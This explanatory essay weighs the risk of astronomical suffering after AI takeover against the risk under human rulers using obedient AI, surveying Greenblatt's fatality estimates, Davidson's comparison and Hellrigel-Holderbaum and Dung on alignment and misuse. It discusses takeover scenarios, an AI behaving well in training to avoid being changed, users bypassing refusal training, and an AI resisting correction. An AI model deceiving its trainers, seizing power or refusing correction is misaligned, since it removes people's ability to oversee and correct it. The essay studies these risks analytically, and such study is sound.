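Most of the goals an AI could have are not about suffering. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare the preferences of whoever controls the future with those that people today would have after long and careful reflection. The two sets of preferences could agree (parallel), be unrelated (orthogonal) or be exact opposites (anti-parallel). Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that because there are so many possible preferences, an agent whose values differ from human ones is much more likely to have unrelated values than opposite ones.

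The argument's terms come from geometry. A set of preferences can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each thing an agent might care about. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if the preferences agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For two random arrows in *n* dimensions, the cosine is typically within about 1/√*n* of zero. With 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, so a random goal would almost never come close to opposing human values.

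Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that some people are sadistic, hateful or vengeful, but they think the large majority of human preferences about others are positive.

This is a good argument against the fear that an AI would want suffering for its own sake. It is much weaker against incidental s-risks, because a paperclip maximiser's goal is already about as unrelated to suffering as a goal can be. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that agents with unrelated values could do devastating harm as a side effect. They even think most of the expected badness of the future lies in futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI. Their optimism is about futures in which humans or their descendants settle space.

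Evolution may have made animals' pain more intense than their pleasure, but it would not have shaped digital workers whose minds were designed from scratch. That offers some comfort, though nobody knows whether such minds would feel good or bad by default.

### Goals that come from training

The geometrical argument assumes that goals are random, but an AI's goals would not be. Developers train AIs on human writing and tasks, and they usually want the AI's goals to concern people. If training goes wrong, the AI may end up with a distorted version of the intended goal, which could still concern people.

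This changes the odds a lot. If training confined an AI's goals to three dimensions, all of them about how people's lives go, a random goal would have a one in four chance of lying within 60 degrees of the exact opposite of human values. It would have the same chance of lying within 60 degrees of human values, and real training would push it towards them. This reply therefore shows only that the number of possible goals is a poor reason to treat cruel goals as practically impossible, not that they are likely.

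Ryan Greenblatt discusses such goals in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He thinks a misaligned AI might have preferences about humans because humans are so prominent in its training. But he expects that, after reflecting on its goals, it would probably prefer something less specific than a particular fate for the people who happen to be alive. He adds that such preferences could make the universe somewhat worse than an empty one, though probably much less bad than one optimised for suffering.

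One reader who replied to Greenblatt doubts that distorted goals would involve real minds. If an AI took over with some human-related goals intact, this reader guesses, then 99% of the time (a figure the reader calls made up) it would run crude simulations of humans constantly praising its work. The example supports the sceptics because an AI that wants praise doesn't need the praise to be sincere, and a recording takes less energy than a person. This reasoning does not cover goals that refer to real experience, such as the goal in Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds, where the AI wants happy creatures but builds them badly.

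### An argument from simplicity

Another argument for scepticism uses a simplicity prior, which assigns a hypothesis a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ before any evidence is considered, where *k* is the length in bits of its shortest full description. If it takes at least 200 bits to describe a future in which an AI simulates sentient minds, the prior probability of that future is below 10⁻⁶⁰. Bostrom estimated in *Superintelligence* that the far future could contain 10⁵⁸ centuries of simulated human life, or 10⁶⁰ years. Even if all those years were miserable, the expected suffering would be less than one year.

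The conclusion depends almost entirely on the guess of 200 bits. At 150 bits, the expected suffering would be about 700 trillion years, far longer than all human lives so far combined.

The argument also applies the simplicity prior to the wrong thing. The prior favours short rules for generating a world, but short rules can have complicated results. A full description of a human brain would take vastly more than 200 bits, yet simple physical laws and a long history have produced billions of brains. An AI with a very simple goal could likewise create complicated minds as a means to that goal. And in a world that already contains brains, describing an AI that copies them takes few extra bits.

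Evidence can also quickly overcome a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior probability below 10⁻⁶⁷, but anyone who looks through the pack can be sure of the order. Knowledge of how developers train AIs is much weaker evidence, but it is still a better guide to an AI's goals than the length of the goals' description.

### Could happiness outweigh the suffering?

A more hopeful argument is that an advanced civilization might cause great suffering but would probably produce even more happiness. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Carl Shulman imagines computers that produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he calls hedonium, and others that produce as much pain as possible, which he calls dolorium. The pleasure and pain of all the humans and animals on Earth would be negligible by comparison. A computer that ran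 minds for some other purpose would also probably produce far less pleasure or pain than one designed to produce it.

Shulman expects hedonium to produce as much pleasure per unit of energy as dolorium produces pain, because pleasure and pain require similar features of a mind, such as memory and a connection to its decisions. A civilization would then produce more pleasure than pain whenever it used more energy on hedonium than on dolorium, and he thinks quite weak benevolence could be enough to ensure this.

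Suppose a civilization uses a millionth of its energy for hedonium and the rest for workers who all suffer. If hedonium produces ten million times as much pleasure per unit of energy as the workers produce suffering, the civilization produces ten times as much pleasure as suffering.

People may find it hard to believe that any pleasure could match the worst pain. Shulman suggests an evolutionary explanation. A fatal injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single sexual encounter increases it, so it makes sense for the injury to feel more intense. A designed mind would not need to share this bias.

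Some of Shulman's readers were unconvinced. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, argued that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that horrific pain is easy to induce while pleasure is hard. Shulman replied that evolution connected pain with injury, and that artificial minds need not have the same connection. Another reader, Hedonic Treader, pointed out that *x* and *y* would probably rise together, because a powerful group that wants hedonium is a natural target for a rival threatening to create dolorium. Someone else asked whether such threats would really be more common than promises of extreme pleasure, a reasonable question that nobody in the discussion answered.

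Knutsson (2017) doubts that it is meaningful to say *P* equals *D*. Nobody can say whether fear takes more energy than pride, because nobody has defined a unit of either, and he thinks pleasure and pain may have the same problem. Some philosophers propose counting the smallest changes in pleasure or pain that a mind can notice. But a machine that experienced as many of these changes as possible might not seem to be suffering especially badly. Knutsson also notes that hardware that produces pain might be easier to build than hardware that produces pleasure, even if both were equally energy-efficient to run.

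The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether the best pleasure and the worst suffering would be equally intense. On some Epicurean views, pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent. If so, there may be no pleasure that matches the worst agony.

Even if Shulman is right, his argument is about the balance between pleasure and suffering, not the amount of suffering. In the example above, nearly all of the civilization's energy supports miserable workers, which would be an astronomical suffering outcome by Sotala and Gloor's definition. The argument is also much more reassuring about a future that moderately kind people control than about one that an indifferent AI controls.

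### What would happen to the people alive today?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known answer in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greenblatt thinks it implausible that everyone would almost certainly die. He estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of the people now alive in expectation, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He divides the danger into three causes.

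| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industry makes Earth unlivable | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| The AIs want to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself is violent | 5% | 25% of people die in expectation |

The figures in the last row assume that industry has not already caused extinction. Greenblatt adds that if humans avoid extinction altogether, about 35% of them will die, which brings the total to roughly half.

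Industry is the largest cause because an AI that wanted to grow quickly might boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials. But Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay this growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually have. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth. An AI would therefore need very little motivation to spare people. It might care about them slightly, or it might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping them alive. Greenblatt puts the chance of some such motivation at perhaps 85%, and the chance that it would then be too weak at around 20%, which leaves about a 70% chance of sufficient motivation.

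If the AIs can reach 50 million galaxies with 10¹¹ stars each, even a billionth of those stars would be five billion, or more than half a star for each person alive. Keeping people only as software would take one star for every 1,600 people. An AI willing to give up at most a thousandth of a star per person would keep people as software but would not keep their bodies alive.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objects that an AI that cared slightly about humans might never give up anything for them. By analogy, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents simply buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the shopping budget on apples. Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means a willingness to make this particular sacrifice for humans. He adds that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Another participant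 doubts that a superintelligence would share this trait, because a general habit of ignoring scale would damage many of its other abilities.

The reader who imagined simulated praise puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. If Greenblatt's estimate of that chance were 15% instead of 85%, and nothing else changed, the chance that a small motivation would save people from the AIs' industry would fall from about 70% to 12%. Most of the disagreement about human survival therefore comes from different guesses about whether an AI would care at all.

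Another reply to Greenblatt argues that an AI would probably kill nearly everyone or hardly anyone. People would fight back if the oceans began to boil, and an AI strong enough to defeat them would have little reason to stop halfway. On this view, the expected share of people who would die after a takeover is about 89%. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* mentions that an AI might also kill people early to stop them from building other AIs. One commenter there, though, puts the chance of billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%.

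None of these figures is an estimate of how many people would suffer. Greenblatt's definition of death includes cases in which an AI alters people without their consent in ways they would consider as bad as death or worse. He also says some survivors could have fates worse than death. His notes therefore only weakly support the view that people would either die quickly or live tolerably. He does clearly think an AI is unlikely to want to hurt people.

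### Prosperous but powerless

Greenblatt excludes cases in which AIs gain power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. Such deals could still leave humans permanently disempowered, but humans might live very well. If humans ended up with only 0.01% of the 50 million galaxies, each person alive today could have more than 60,000 stars.

The case for expecting tolerable survival is economic. AIs that worked much better than humans could become far richer by selling their labour, so they would have little to gain from robbing people. Robbing people could also hurt them, because AIs with different goals would need laws to protect their property from one another, and a successful attack on human property would weaken those laws. Rich countries do not seize the savings of everyone over 80, even though most people of that age could not fight back, partly because younger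 people would wonder who was next. AIs would have a similar worry, since newer models would eventually make them obsolete too.

This is a reasonable argument against assuming that powerful AIs would have to rob or kill people. But the AIs might agree on laws that protected all AIs and no humans. By then, people would have almost nothing to trade, and the AIs might find the metal in human cities more useful than human labour. Human societies have often fared badly when a much more powerful society wanted their resources, even when the more powerful side was politically divided.

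Property laws also protect only those who can own property. A society could pay every human pension and still depend on the labour of miserable digital minds that owned nothing. The economic argument therefore makes tolerable survival for humans more plausible, but it is no reason to expect less suffering among digital minds.

### Would a weaker AI cause more suffering?

Some AIs might have a use for living people. Among AIs that defeat humanity, the weaker ones would arguably cause more suffering. A very capable AI might win within days, before most people understood what was happening, while a less capable one might have to fight a long war with crude weapons, and might then need human bodies or labour because it could not yet build replacements.

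An AI with a strange preference about people might confine and modify real humans if it lacked the skill to make a substitute. Humans treat animals in a similar way. They farm animals partly because they cannot yet make meat and leather as cheaply without them. They also breed dogs into shapes that cause chronic pain, although a more advanced civilization might be able to satisfy the desire for a dog without using a real one.

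On this view, the most dangerous AI could defeat humanity but would still need humans. So if alignment is going to fail, it would be better for that to happen later, when the AI is more capable.

Greenblatt agrees that a weaker AI would probably kill a higher fraction of people while taking over, because it would have more difficulty ensuring victory otherwise. He also notes that an AI might keep people alive because it temporarily needed human allies.

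One objection is that a weaker AI is more likely to fail, and that a failed attempt could serve as a warning that persuades people to take the danger seriously. Defenders of the argument can reply that they are comparing only AIs that win. That reply supports the comparison but not the advice to delay, because delay also changes the chance that the AI wins. Suppose a weaker AI would win 30% of the time and a stronger one 90%. Waiting for the stronger AI would reduce expected suffering only if a victory by the weaker one caused more than three times as much suffering as a victory by the stronger one. Including the value of a warning from a failed attempt would further weaken the case for waiting.

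The later digital minds are a bigger problem for the argument. If eight billion people endured 20 years of war and forced labour, they would suffer for 160 billion years in total. The 10¹⁶ suffering digital minds estimated earlier for a single star would add more than 60,000 times as much suffering every year as all 20 of those years. With a millionth as many minds, one star would add less suffering in a year than the 20 years did, but a galaxy of such stars would add billions of times more than the 20 years did, every year.

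A weak AI would also be unlikely to stay weak after it won. It would stop using human bodies once it could build something better, and its future might then look much like that of an AI that had been strong from the start. Either AI might build replacements for humans that could also suffer. The AI's capability at takeover could therefore matter greatly to people alive today but make little difference to total suffering. Capability would matter more to the total if a weaker AI were also less able to defeat its rivals, because a conflict between AIs could continue long after the last human had died.

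### Estimates of the probability

None of these writers gives a probability of astronomical suffering given takeover, so the table shows estimates of the most closely related quantities.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Gloor | S-risks in general, whether or not AIs take over | Comparable to the probability of extinction | Examples and arguments |
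| Brauner and Grosse-Holz | Future agents whose values are largely opposite to human ones | "Fairly unlikely" | The number of possible values |
| Redwood Research | Many deaths because AIs want to kill people or change them drastically, given takeover | About 8% | Greenblatt's judgement |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | A catastrophe from a reversed goal | 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten | An informal guess in an online discussion |
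| The simplicity argument | An AI that simulates sentient minds | Below 1 in 10⁶⁰ | A guess about the length of a description |

Greenblatt's estimate is the only one in the table that assumes a takeover, and it is about people alive today. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He also doubts that moderate disagreements about the number of deaths should change what people do.

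Combining these figures would be a mistake, because Sotala and Gloor's claim that s-risks are about as probable as extinction does not assume a takeover. It also covers s-risks that a superintelligent AI might prevent. Their claim and Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover therefore do not imply a 25% chance of an s-risk after a takeover.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from an initial failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that evidence for one step does not support the whole sequence. The same standard would apply to each step by which an indifferent AI might cause vast suffering. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate a probability even for extinction.

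Estimates of human deaths are not enough to determine how likely vast suffering is, because extinction and vast suffering can occur together or separately. If an AI had a 25% chance of killing everyone, the chance of vast suffering could be anything from zero to 100%.

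## The view that humans in control of AI are the greater danger

A takeover raises the risk of astronomical suffering only if AI rule would lead to more suffering than the human rule it replaces. Some researchers doubt that it would. Humans with obedient AI could settle the same galaxies as an AI that took over, and some humans, unlike a paperclip maximiser, enjoy cruelty or believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

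Humans would probably also create far more minds. A paperclip maximiser might use a millionth of a star's energy to run minds, while a human civilization might use half of it for descendants, companions and servants. If the same share of minds suffered in both cases, 500,000 times as many would suffer under human rule. Both fractions are guesses, but if humans did create far more minds, they might have to treat the average mind much better than an indifferent AI would just to cause no more suffering overall.

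### Cruel rulers with obedient AI

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry about what malevolent people might do with advanced AI. They call people malevolent if they have at least some of four traits to an extreme degree: Machiavellianism (manipulating people without moral scruple), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They think Hitler, Mao and Stalin all fit. Hitler had his men film the slow hanging of the plotters who tried to kill him in 1944, and Albert Speer recalled that Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly.

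Past tyrants needed many people to obey them, and they eventually died. A ruler whose AI did all the work wouldn't need anyone to obey him, and he might never die if he could copy his mind onto a computer. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with both advantages, and they consider this a significant s-risk because nobody would be left to restrain the ruler's sadism.

Few people are that cruel, but rulers are not a random sample. If one person in a hundred were malevolent, and malevolent people were ten times as likely as others to rule the world, about 9% of rulers would be malevolent. Althaus and Baumann think such people may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, partly because many malevolent people crave power.

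They admit that the historical evidence is weak. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extremist ideas may explain atrocities better than anyone's personality. This is a serious problem for general claims about malevolent leaders and war, but it matters less for the scenario of an immortal sadist with obedient AI, which requires only one such person to gain power.

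Keeping malevolent people out of power would be difficult. Most tests for malevolent traits are interviews or questionnaires, in which a clever person can lie. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are those with enough self-control to avoid ever being diagnosed or convicted, so they recommend research on tests that are hard to fool.

### Retribution without end

A ruler who does not enjoy causing pain might still inflict it out of duty. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are certain they are right, divide humanity into good and evil, and will use any means to win. It attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800, or about 174 million, to fanatical actors. Many fanatical ideologies also hold that their enemies deserve extreme punishment.

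The same essay reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. Respondents said whether, if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish evil people forever with extreme suffering. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% agreed, also chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did.

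If the roughly 10¹¹ humans born so far lived for 30 years on average, they lived for about three trillion years in total. If one per cent of eight billion people, or 80 million, were kept in a permanent hell, they would together endure that many years of torment in less than 40,000 years. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* points out that a fanatic's "wrongdoers" may include everyone who rejects the ideology, which could mean most of humanity.

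Agreeing with a survey question takes no effort, and few of these respondents would be willing to run a torture chamber themselves. But a ruler with obedient AI would only have to give the order. Even the highest figure is also far from a majority, so the survey is more worrying as evidence of what one person might do with absolute power than of what a country would vote for.

Some people hope that humanity will settle its moral disagreements through a long period of reflection before it decides what to do with the universe. Fanatics would probably resist this, because they regard doubt as evil and do not want to reconsider their views. They might also use AI to prevent anyone else from reconsidering.

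### Indifference and factory farming

Most suffering under human rule might come from people who have no wish to hurt anyone. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, uses factory farming as the main precedent. Farms keep tens of billions of animals in conditions that he thinks anyone would call torture if the victims were human. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts the number killed at hundreds of billions a year, which would be more than the number of humans who have ever lived. This figure is presumably higher because it includes fish.

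Bentham's Bulldog thinks nearly everyone opposes this suffering and most people would end it if they could, but they still buy the meat. In the earlier comparison of painful and painless methods, an indifferent AI would use no extra resources to avoid causing pain, while most shoppers would pay something extra, but not enough to cover the difference in price. A society of fairly kind people can therefore treat farmed animals much as an indifferent AI would.

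He worries that people will build digital versions of factory farms, because few people think AI consciousness matters much. He is more worried about wild animals than farmed ones. Most wild animals die young and painfully, yet people generally want to preserve nature as it is. A civilization that valued wilderness might spread it to other planets.

Factory farming is good evidence that people will tolerate vast suffering when avoiding it is expensive, but weak evidence about how expensive avoiding it will be in future. Engineers might be able to redesign a digital worker so that it feels no pain, which farmers cannot easily do with a chicken.

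People may not become wiser. Bentham's Bulldog quotes the philosopher Evan Williams, who doubts that any past society avoided all three of systematic oppression, needless war and routine torture. It would be a suspicious coincidence if such moral disasters had ended just in time for the present generation. People may also not follow good advice. Many who are convinced they should give up meat still eat it, so a world leader might well ignore an AI adviser that recommended something stranger.

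Current policy offers little reassurance about animals. A review published by the Center for Reducing Suffering found that AI governance documents systematically leave out animals' interests and, when they mention animals, usually treat them as resources or parts of an ecosystem.

### Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeover

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares a takeover by AI systems with a takeover by a person or small group using AI. He leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad, though he calls his paper a rough research note. His comparison covers the overall value of the two futures, of which suffering is only one part.

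He thinks today's AI models are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, and he attributes this to training. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, while developers reward models for seeming helpful and kind. Developers can also monitor a model much more closely than a society can monitor its citizens.

Readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* doubted that good behaviour reveals good goals, because a clever AI with almost any goal would behave well in training to stop its developers from changing it. One reader described Anthropic's model Claude as a fictional character that the underlying AI plays. Another replied that someone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that person. The reply is fair, but the situation that matters here is ruling the world, which no model has ever done.

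Davidson then points out that an AI or a human that seizes power is probably worse than average, so it is wrong to compare the average AI with the average human. This affects AI more, since people know less about what AI values will be. Suppose that human values average 50 on some scale of goodness, with a standard deviation of 10, and that AI values average 60, with a standard deviation of 30. If both are normally distributed and only agents that score below 40 seize power, the AIs that do so will average about 22 and the humans about 35, even though the average AI is better than the average human.

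He does not think the effect is that large. Whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it defers to people and respects the law, and less on how good its long-term goals are. Developers might give an AI decent goals but fail to make it defer. A takeover would then be strong evidence that training for deference had failed and only moderate evidence that the AI's other values were bad.

Selection also makes human control of AI worse, because the sort of person who seizes the world is likely to be self-obsessed and ruthless. Davidson adds that such people are often cruel because cruelty is useful to them, and that they might behave better once they had absolute power and all the wealth they could want. That may be true of people who are merely ambitious, but it gives no reason to expect better of sadists and fanatics.

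His next factor, which matters most for s-risks, is that humans are more likely than AIs to do evil things out of sadism or revenge. Developers will try not to train these traits into AI, and an AI with alien goals would have no reason to have them. A reader who agreed listed many other motives people have for hurting each other, including envy, religious dogma, tradition and a belief that suffering gives life meaning. The argument is strong where cruelty is an end in itself, but it does not cover an AI that threatens a rival, or one whose workers suffer because pain makes them efficient.

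Davidson also thinks AI would be more competent and would avoid disastrous mistakes in handling threats and commitments. He calls this "a very big deal", but accepts that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. Intelligence might not be enough to prevent conflict, however. In the earlier example, two AIs each demanded 60% of a resource and ended up at war, even though neither made an error in reasoning.

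His main worry about AI is that a growing share of future training may consist of automated tasks, such as writing software, with little reward for kindness. An AI trained mainly this way might care about efficiency and finishing tasks on time, and use the universe for something humans would find worthless. Several readers thought this outcome much more likely than he does, because AI systems often learn goals their trainers did not intend.

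That objection is strong against his view of the overall value of the future but weaker if the question is suffering, because a worthless universe might contain no suffering. The same applies to the objection that AI is much more likely than a human ruler to cause extinction.

### How far would a tyrant's cruelty reach?

Some of Davidson's readers thought a human ruler's weaknesses would protect everyone else, because humans need sleep, grow old and can be killed, and most want other people's love or respect. Someone replied that a ruler with powerful AI might become immortal and almost impossible to assassinate. Someone else thought AI companions could replace human ones, since they could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive. A ruler's need for other people is also not much protection if the ruler wants to be feared.

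Another objection is that few people care strongly about what happens in other galaxies. The tyrant might make life terrible nearby while most of the universe, which he would never see, turned out quite well. One reader replied that people often have ugly views about how everyone ought to live, and that a selfish ruler would want distant galaxies for his own use rather than leave them to free people.

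Even if the objection is right, a ruler who cared about only one star system could still torment 100 trillion times as many minds as there have been humans, at Bostrom's estimate of 10²⁵ minds per star. A stronger limit on the suffering is that most selfish rulers would not want to do this.

Another reader thought the comparison should be between worlds where alignment barely fails and worlds where it barely succeeds, because those are the worlds that extra alignment work could affect. An AI that barely failed to be aligned would be more likely to keep some human values. This strengthens Davidson's argument if the surviving values are kindness and concern for people, but Tomasik fears such near misses most.

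### Which alignment methods help a dictator?

Success at alignment could make a cruel ruler more dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine this trade-off for AGI in *Misalignment or misuse?*. An AGI may disempower humanity if its goals differ from those its designers intended, but if it does what its controllers want, they may use it to dominate everyone else. A would-be dictator could not easily carry out a long plan with an AI that kept pursuing its own goals, so alignment removes an obstacle for him.

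Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the trade-off is common but not inevitable. An aligned AI is always aligned with some group, and that alignment does not protect people outside the group. If the group included every being whose interests matter morally, an AI that stayed aligned with it would protect them all.

The trade-off also depends on whether the AI's goals change along with its controllers' goals. Under *dynamic* alignment they do, while under *static* alignment the two match now but may diverge later. A dictator would much prefer dynamic alignment, because he could give new orders as his plans developed. Static alignment is less useful to him, but it may turn into misalignment as people's goals change.

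The table shows how several methods might affect the danger of misuse.

| Method | What it does | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Trains a model on ratings of its answers by people or another AI | Probably raises the danger, because the model becomes more useful to whoever directs it |
| Representation engineering | Alters a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest | Probably raises the danger, because the same technique can make a model dishonest |
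| Corrigibility | Makes an AI accept changes to its goals | Probably raises the danger, because whoever controls the AI can give it harmful goals |
| Robustness | Keeps an AI's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs | Need not raise the danger, and may stop users from tricking the AI |
| An inclusive target | Aligns an AI with the interests of everyone who matters morally | Need not raise the danger unless someone retrains the AI |
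| Closed-ended goals | Limits what an AI tries to achieve in time and space | Need not raise the danger |

Developers already use feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this protection is shallow. Users have repeatedly found prompts that get around it, and a small amount of further training can remove it. Developers are more worrying than users because they can retrain a model however they like, and a government could force them to do so. An inclusive target therefore protects people only while nobody with access to the model wants to replace that target.

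An AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse might protect itself, since it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. But an AI that refuses a dictator's new orders may also refuse an honest engineer's correction. Corrigibility guards against misalignment by letting people change the AI's goals, but it is dangerous because malicious people could change them too. No purely technical method seems able to tell the two cases apart, because they differ in who is giving the orders.

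A partially aligned AI could pose both dangers. It might obey well enough to help someone cause a catastrophe but not be aligned enough to rule out a later takeover.

Some social measures look better because they could reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend less competitive development, independent risk assessments before companies deploy AI, and clear legal liability for harm. They are less sure about publishing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Publishing them helps independent safety researchers and makes it harder for a few people to monopolise AI, but it also lets anyone retrain the model.

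They call their conclusions speculative and discuss only a few techniques. The catastrophes they have in mind are mainly domination and death, so the misuse they describe would not always cause vast suffering. For example, a dictator who wanted only to be rich and safe might disempower everyone without tormenting anyone.

### Leighton and Veldran on flawed values

In July 2026, Jonathan Leighton and David Veldran argued in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that the underlying problem is values more than technology, because societies do not prioritize preventing suffering. In *Governing to prevent the worst suffering*, Leighton extends this criticism beyond AI, for example to governments that deny morphine to dying patients.

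Leighton and Veldran divide AI-driven suffering into three categories. One is human misuse, which includes surveillance and repression by governments, more intensive factory farming, and companies creating AI systems that can suffer, as a by-product of other work. Another is uncontrolled misaligned AI, which includes systems that exploit people as resources, retaliate against them or hurt them to force compliance.

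They think others have overlooked their remaining category, uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. Here the AI pursues the values its makers gave it, but people can no longer correct it. It might preserve present attitudes to animals forever, expand factory farming, or make many copies of lives that contain severe and chronic suffering. Static alignment could lead to this outcome. An AI with fixed values would be less useful to a dictator, but it would also keep any moral mistakes in those values.

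Leighton and Veldran recommend that policymakers and developers:

- make preventing suffering a priority in AI governance and development;
- assess how AI systems affect suffering;
- ensure responsible human control over AI systems;
- pursue international cooperation based on compassionate values.

Even if human values are the problem, people who keep control can still change their minds, while an AI that has locked in today's values will not. Recommending human control is therefore reasonable if the people in control are willing to listen, which is presumably why Leighton and Veldran specify *responsible* control.

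The categories help show that alignment alone would not prevent vast suffering, but they do little to identify the worst source. They include unemployment and addictive products alongside possible cosmic disasters, and Leighton and Veldran do not rank them by probability or size. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* proposes comparing such problems by how much suffering is at stake, how solvable they are and how little attention they receive.

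### The case for human rule

Defenders of human rule can accept nearly all of these dangers and still prefer it to AI rule. Sotala pointed to human empathy, but human societies also have moral rules, independent courts and the separation of powers, which restrain people who lack empathy. None of these would restrain an indifferent AI after a takeover.

Unlike an indifferent AI, humans can also be open to persuasion. If Bentham's Bulldog is right that nearly everyone dislikes what happens on factory farms, campaigners only have to make it cheap and easy to avoid animal suffering, which is much more manageable than convincing the public that it is bad.

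People also organise against suffering under human rule. Opponents of slavery formed movements, won over voters and politicians, and eventually changed the law in many countries. Enslaved people took part by escaping, rebelling and describing what had happened to them. Animals cannot do most of this, but they have human advocates. Digital minds might be able to plead for themselves, though their owners could train them not to.

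The ability to correct mistakes could matter a great deal because the future is so long. If a human civilization has a 10% chance each century of permanently ending some cruel practice, the practice will last ten centuries on average. An AI that never reconsiders might continue it for a billion years, a million times as long. In the example at the start of this section, the human civilization had 500,000 times as many victims at any one time. If there was one victim for every billion minds, the AI would still cause about twice as much suffering in total.

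A lower chance of reform could easily reverse this result. If the chance were 1% a century, human rule would cause five times as much suffering as the AI. The argument for human rule therefore depends heavily on people remaining able to make reforms.

Powerful AI could take that ability away even if it stayed obedient, through the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Strikes and mutinies would no longer threaten a government whose factories and armies ran on AI. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that even AI systems aligned with particular people or groups could leave civilization pursuing growth for its own sake, which no one wants.

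### Democratic control and control by one person

The case for human rule is strongest when control is widely shared. People who would create a hell were a minority in every country surveyed, and sadists are presumably a much smaller minority, so neither group could easily get its way through fair elections. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that totalitarian regimes were responsible for 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800, other authoritarian regimes for 30%, and democracies for less than 3%.

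The figure for democracies is less impressive than it looks, partly because there were few of them for much of the period. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also points to the "Jakarta Method", the killing of between 500,000 and one million people in 1965–66 with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers. A count that assigns deaths to the regime that did the killing would leave out this kind of responsibility. Democracies still look much safer than dictatorships for their own citizens.

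Democracies look far worse if animals count. The estimates of mass violence leave out factory farming, which many democracies permit and their voters support with their purchases. Elections are a poor remedy when most voters benefit from the cruelty and none of the victims can vote. Digital minds might be in the same position, and giving them the vote would cause other problems, since their owners could copy them by the billion. Under democratic control, neglect is a much greater danger than deliberate torment. Democracy would probably still do better than an indifferent AI if reformers could keep working and nobody had locked in the values of the time.

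When one person has control, nearly all these safeguards disappear. The victims would depend on that person's empathy, and campaigners would have to persuade someone who could silence them. Davidson's argument is most convincing in this case. Many dictators might do nothing terrible with distant galaxies, but a sadist would want suffering for its own sake, so even a small chance of a sadist taking control could matter more than all the other possible dictators.

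Suppose that 9% of such rulers are malevolent and that one in a hundred of those creates 10²⁵ tormented minds. Suppose also that an indifferent AI runs 10²⁵ workers and has a 1% chance of finding pain efficient. The AI would cause as much expected suffering as the human ruler only if 9% of its workers suffered in that case. If only one in a billion did, the human ruler would cause 90 million times as much expected suffering. Nobody knows these probabilities, so the example shows only that one-person rule could be worse than takeover by an indifferent AI, even if most dictators were not especially cruel.

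Democratic control could also turn into control by one person. A leader who commanded obedient AI would need far fewer people to help with a coup, and a thief who copied a model's weights might not need control of a country. One of Davidson's readers thought anyone able to steal weights from a large company or government would probably use them to do worse things than a typical AI would do after taking over. Better security for model weights would reduce that danger and, the same reader noted, the danger of AI takeover.

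## What goals AI systems acquire when training goes wrong

Developers cannot write an AI's goals by hand. They reward some outputs and penalise others, and the model ends up with whatever tendencies this produces. If training goes wrong, the model's goals could differ from what developers intended in at least four ways, each of which would lead to a different future after a takeover.

| How the goals fail | Example | What a takeover would lead to |
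|---|---|---|
| They are unrelated to people | An AI that wants only high scores | Suffering as a by-product if pain is efficient, or as a threat against AIs that care |
| They are distorted human goals | An AI that wants people to be happy but misunderstands happiness | Vast numbers of minds with badly designed lives |
| They are reversed | An AI that seeks whatever its designers ranked lowest | As much torment as possible |
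| They are spiteful | An AI that wants others not to get what they want | Deliberate harm to rivals, survivors or minds it creates as victims |

An AI could have a mixture of these. Reversed goals and spite are easy to confuse because both would make an AI hostile, but an AI with reversed goals opposes what its designers value, while a spiteful one opposes whatever the other party wants.

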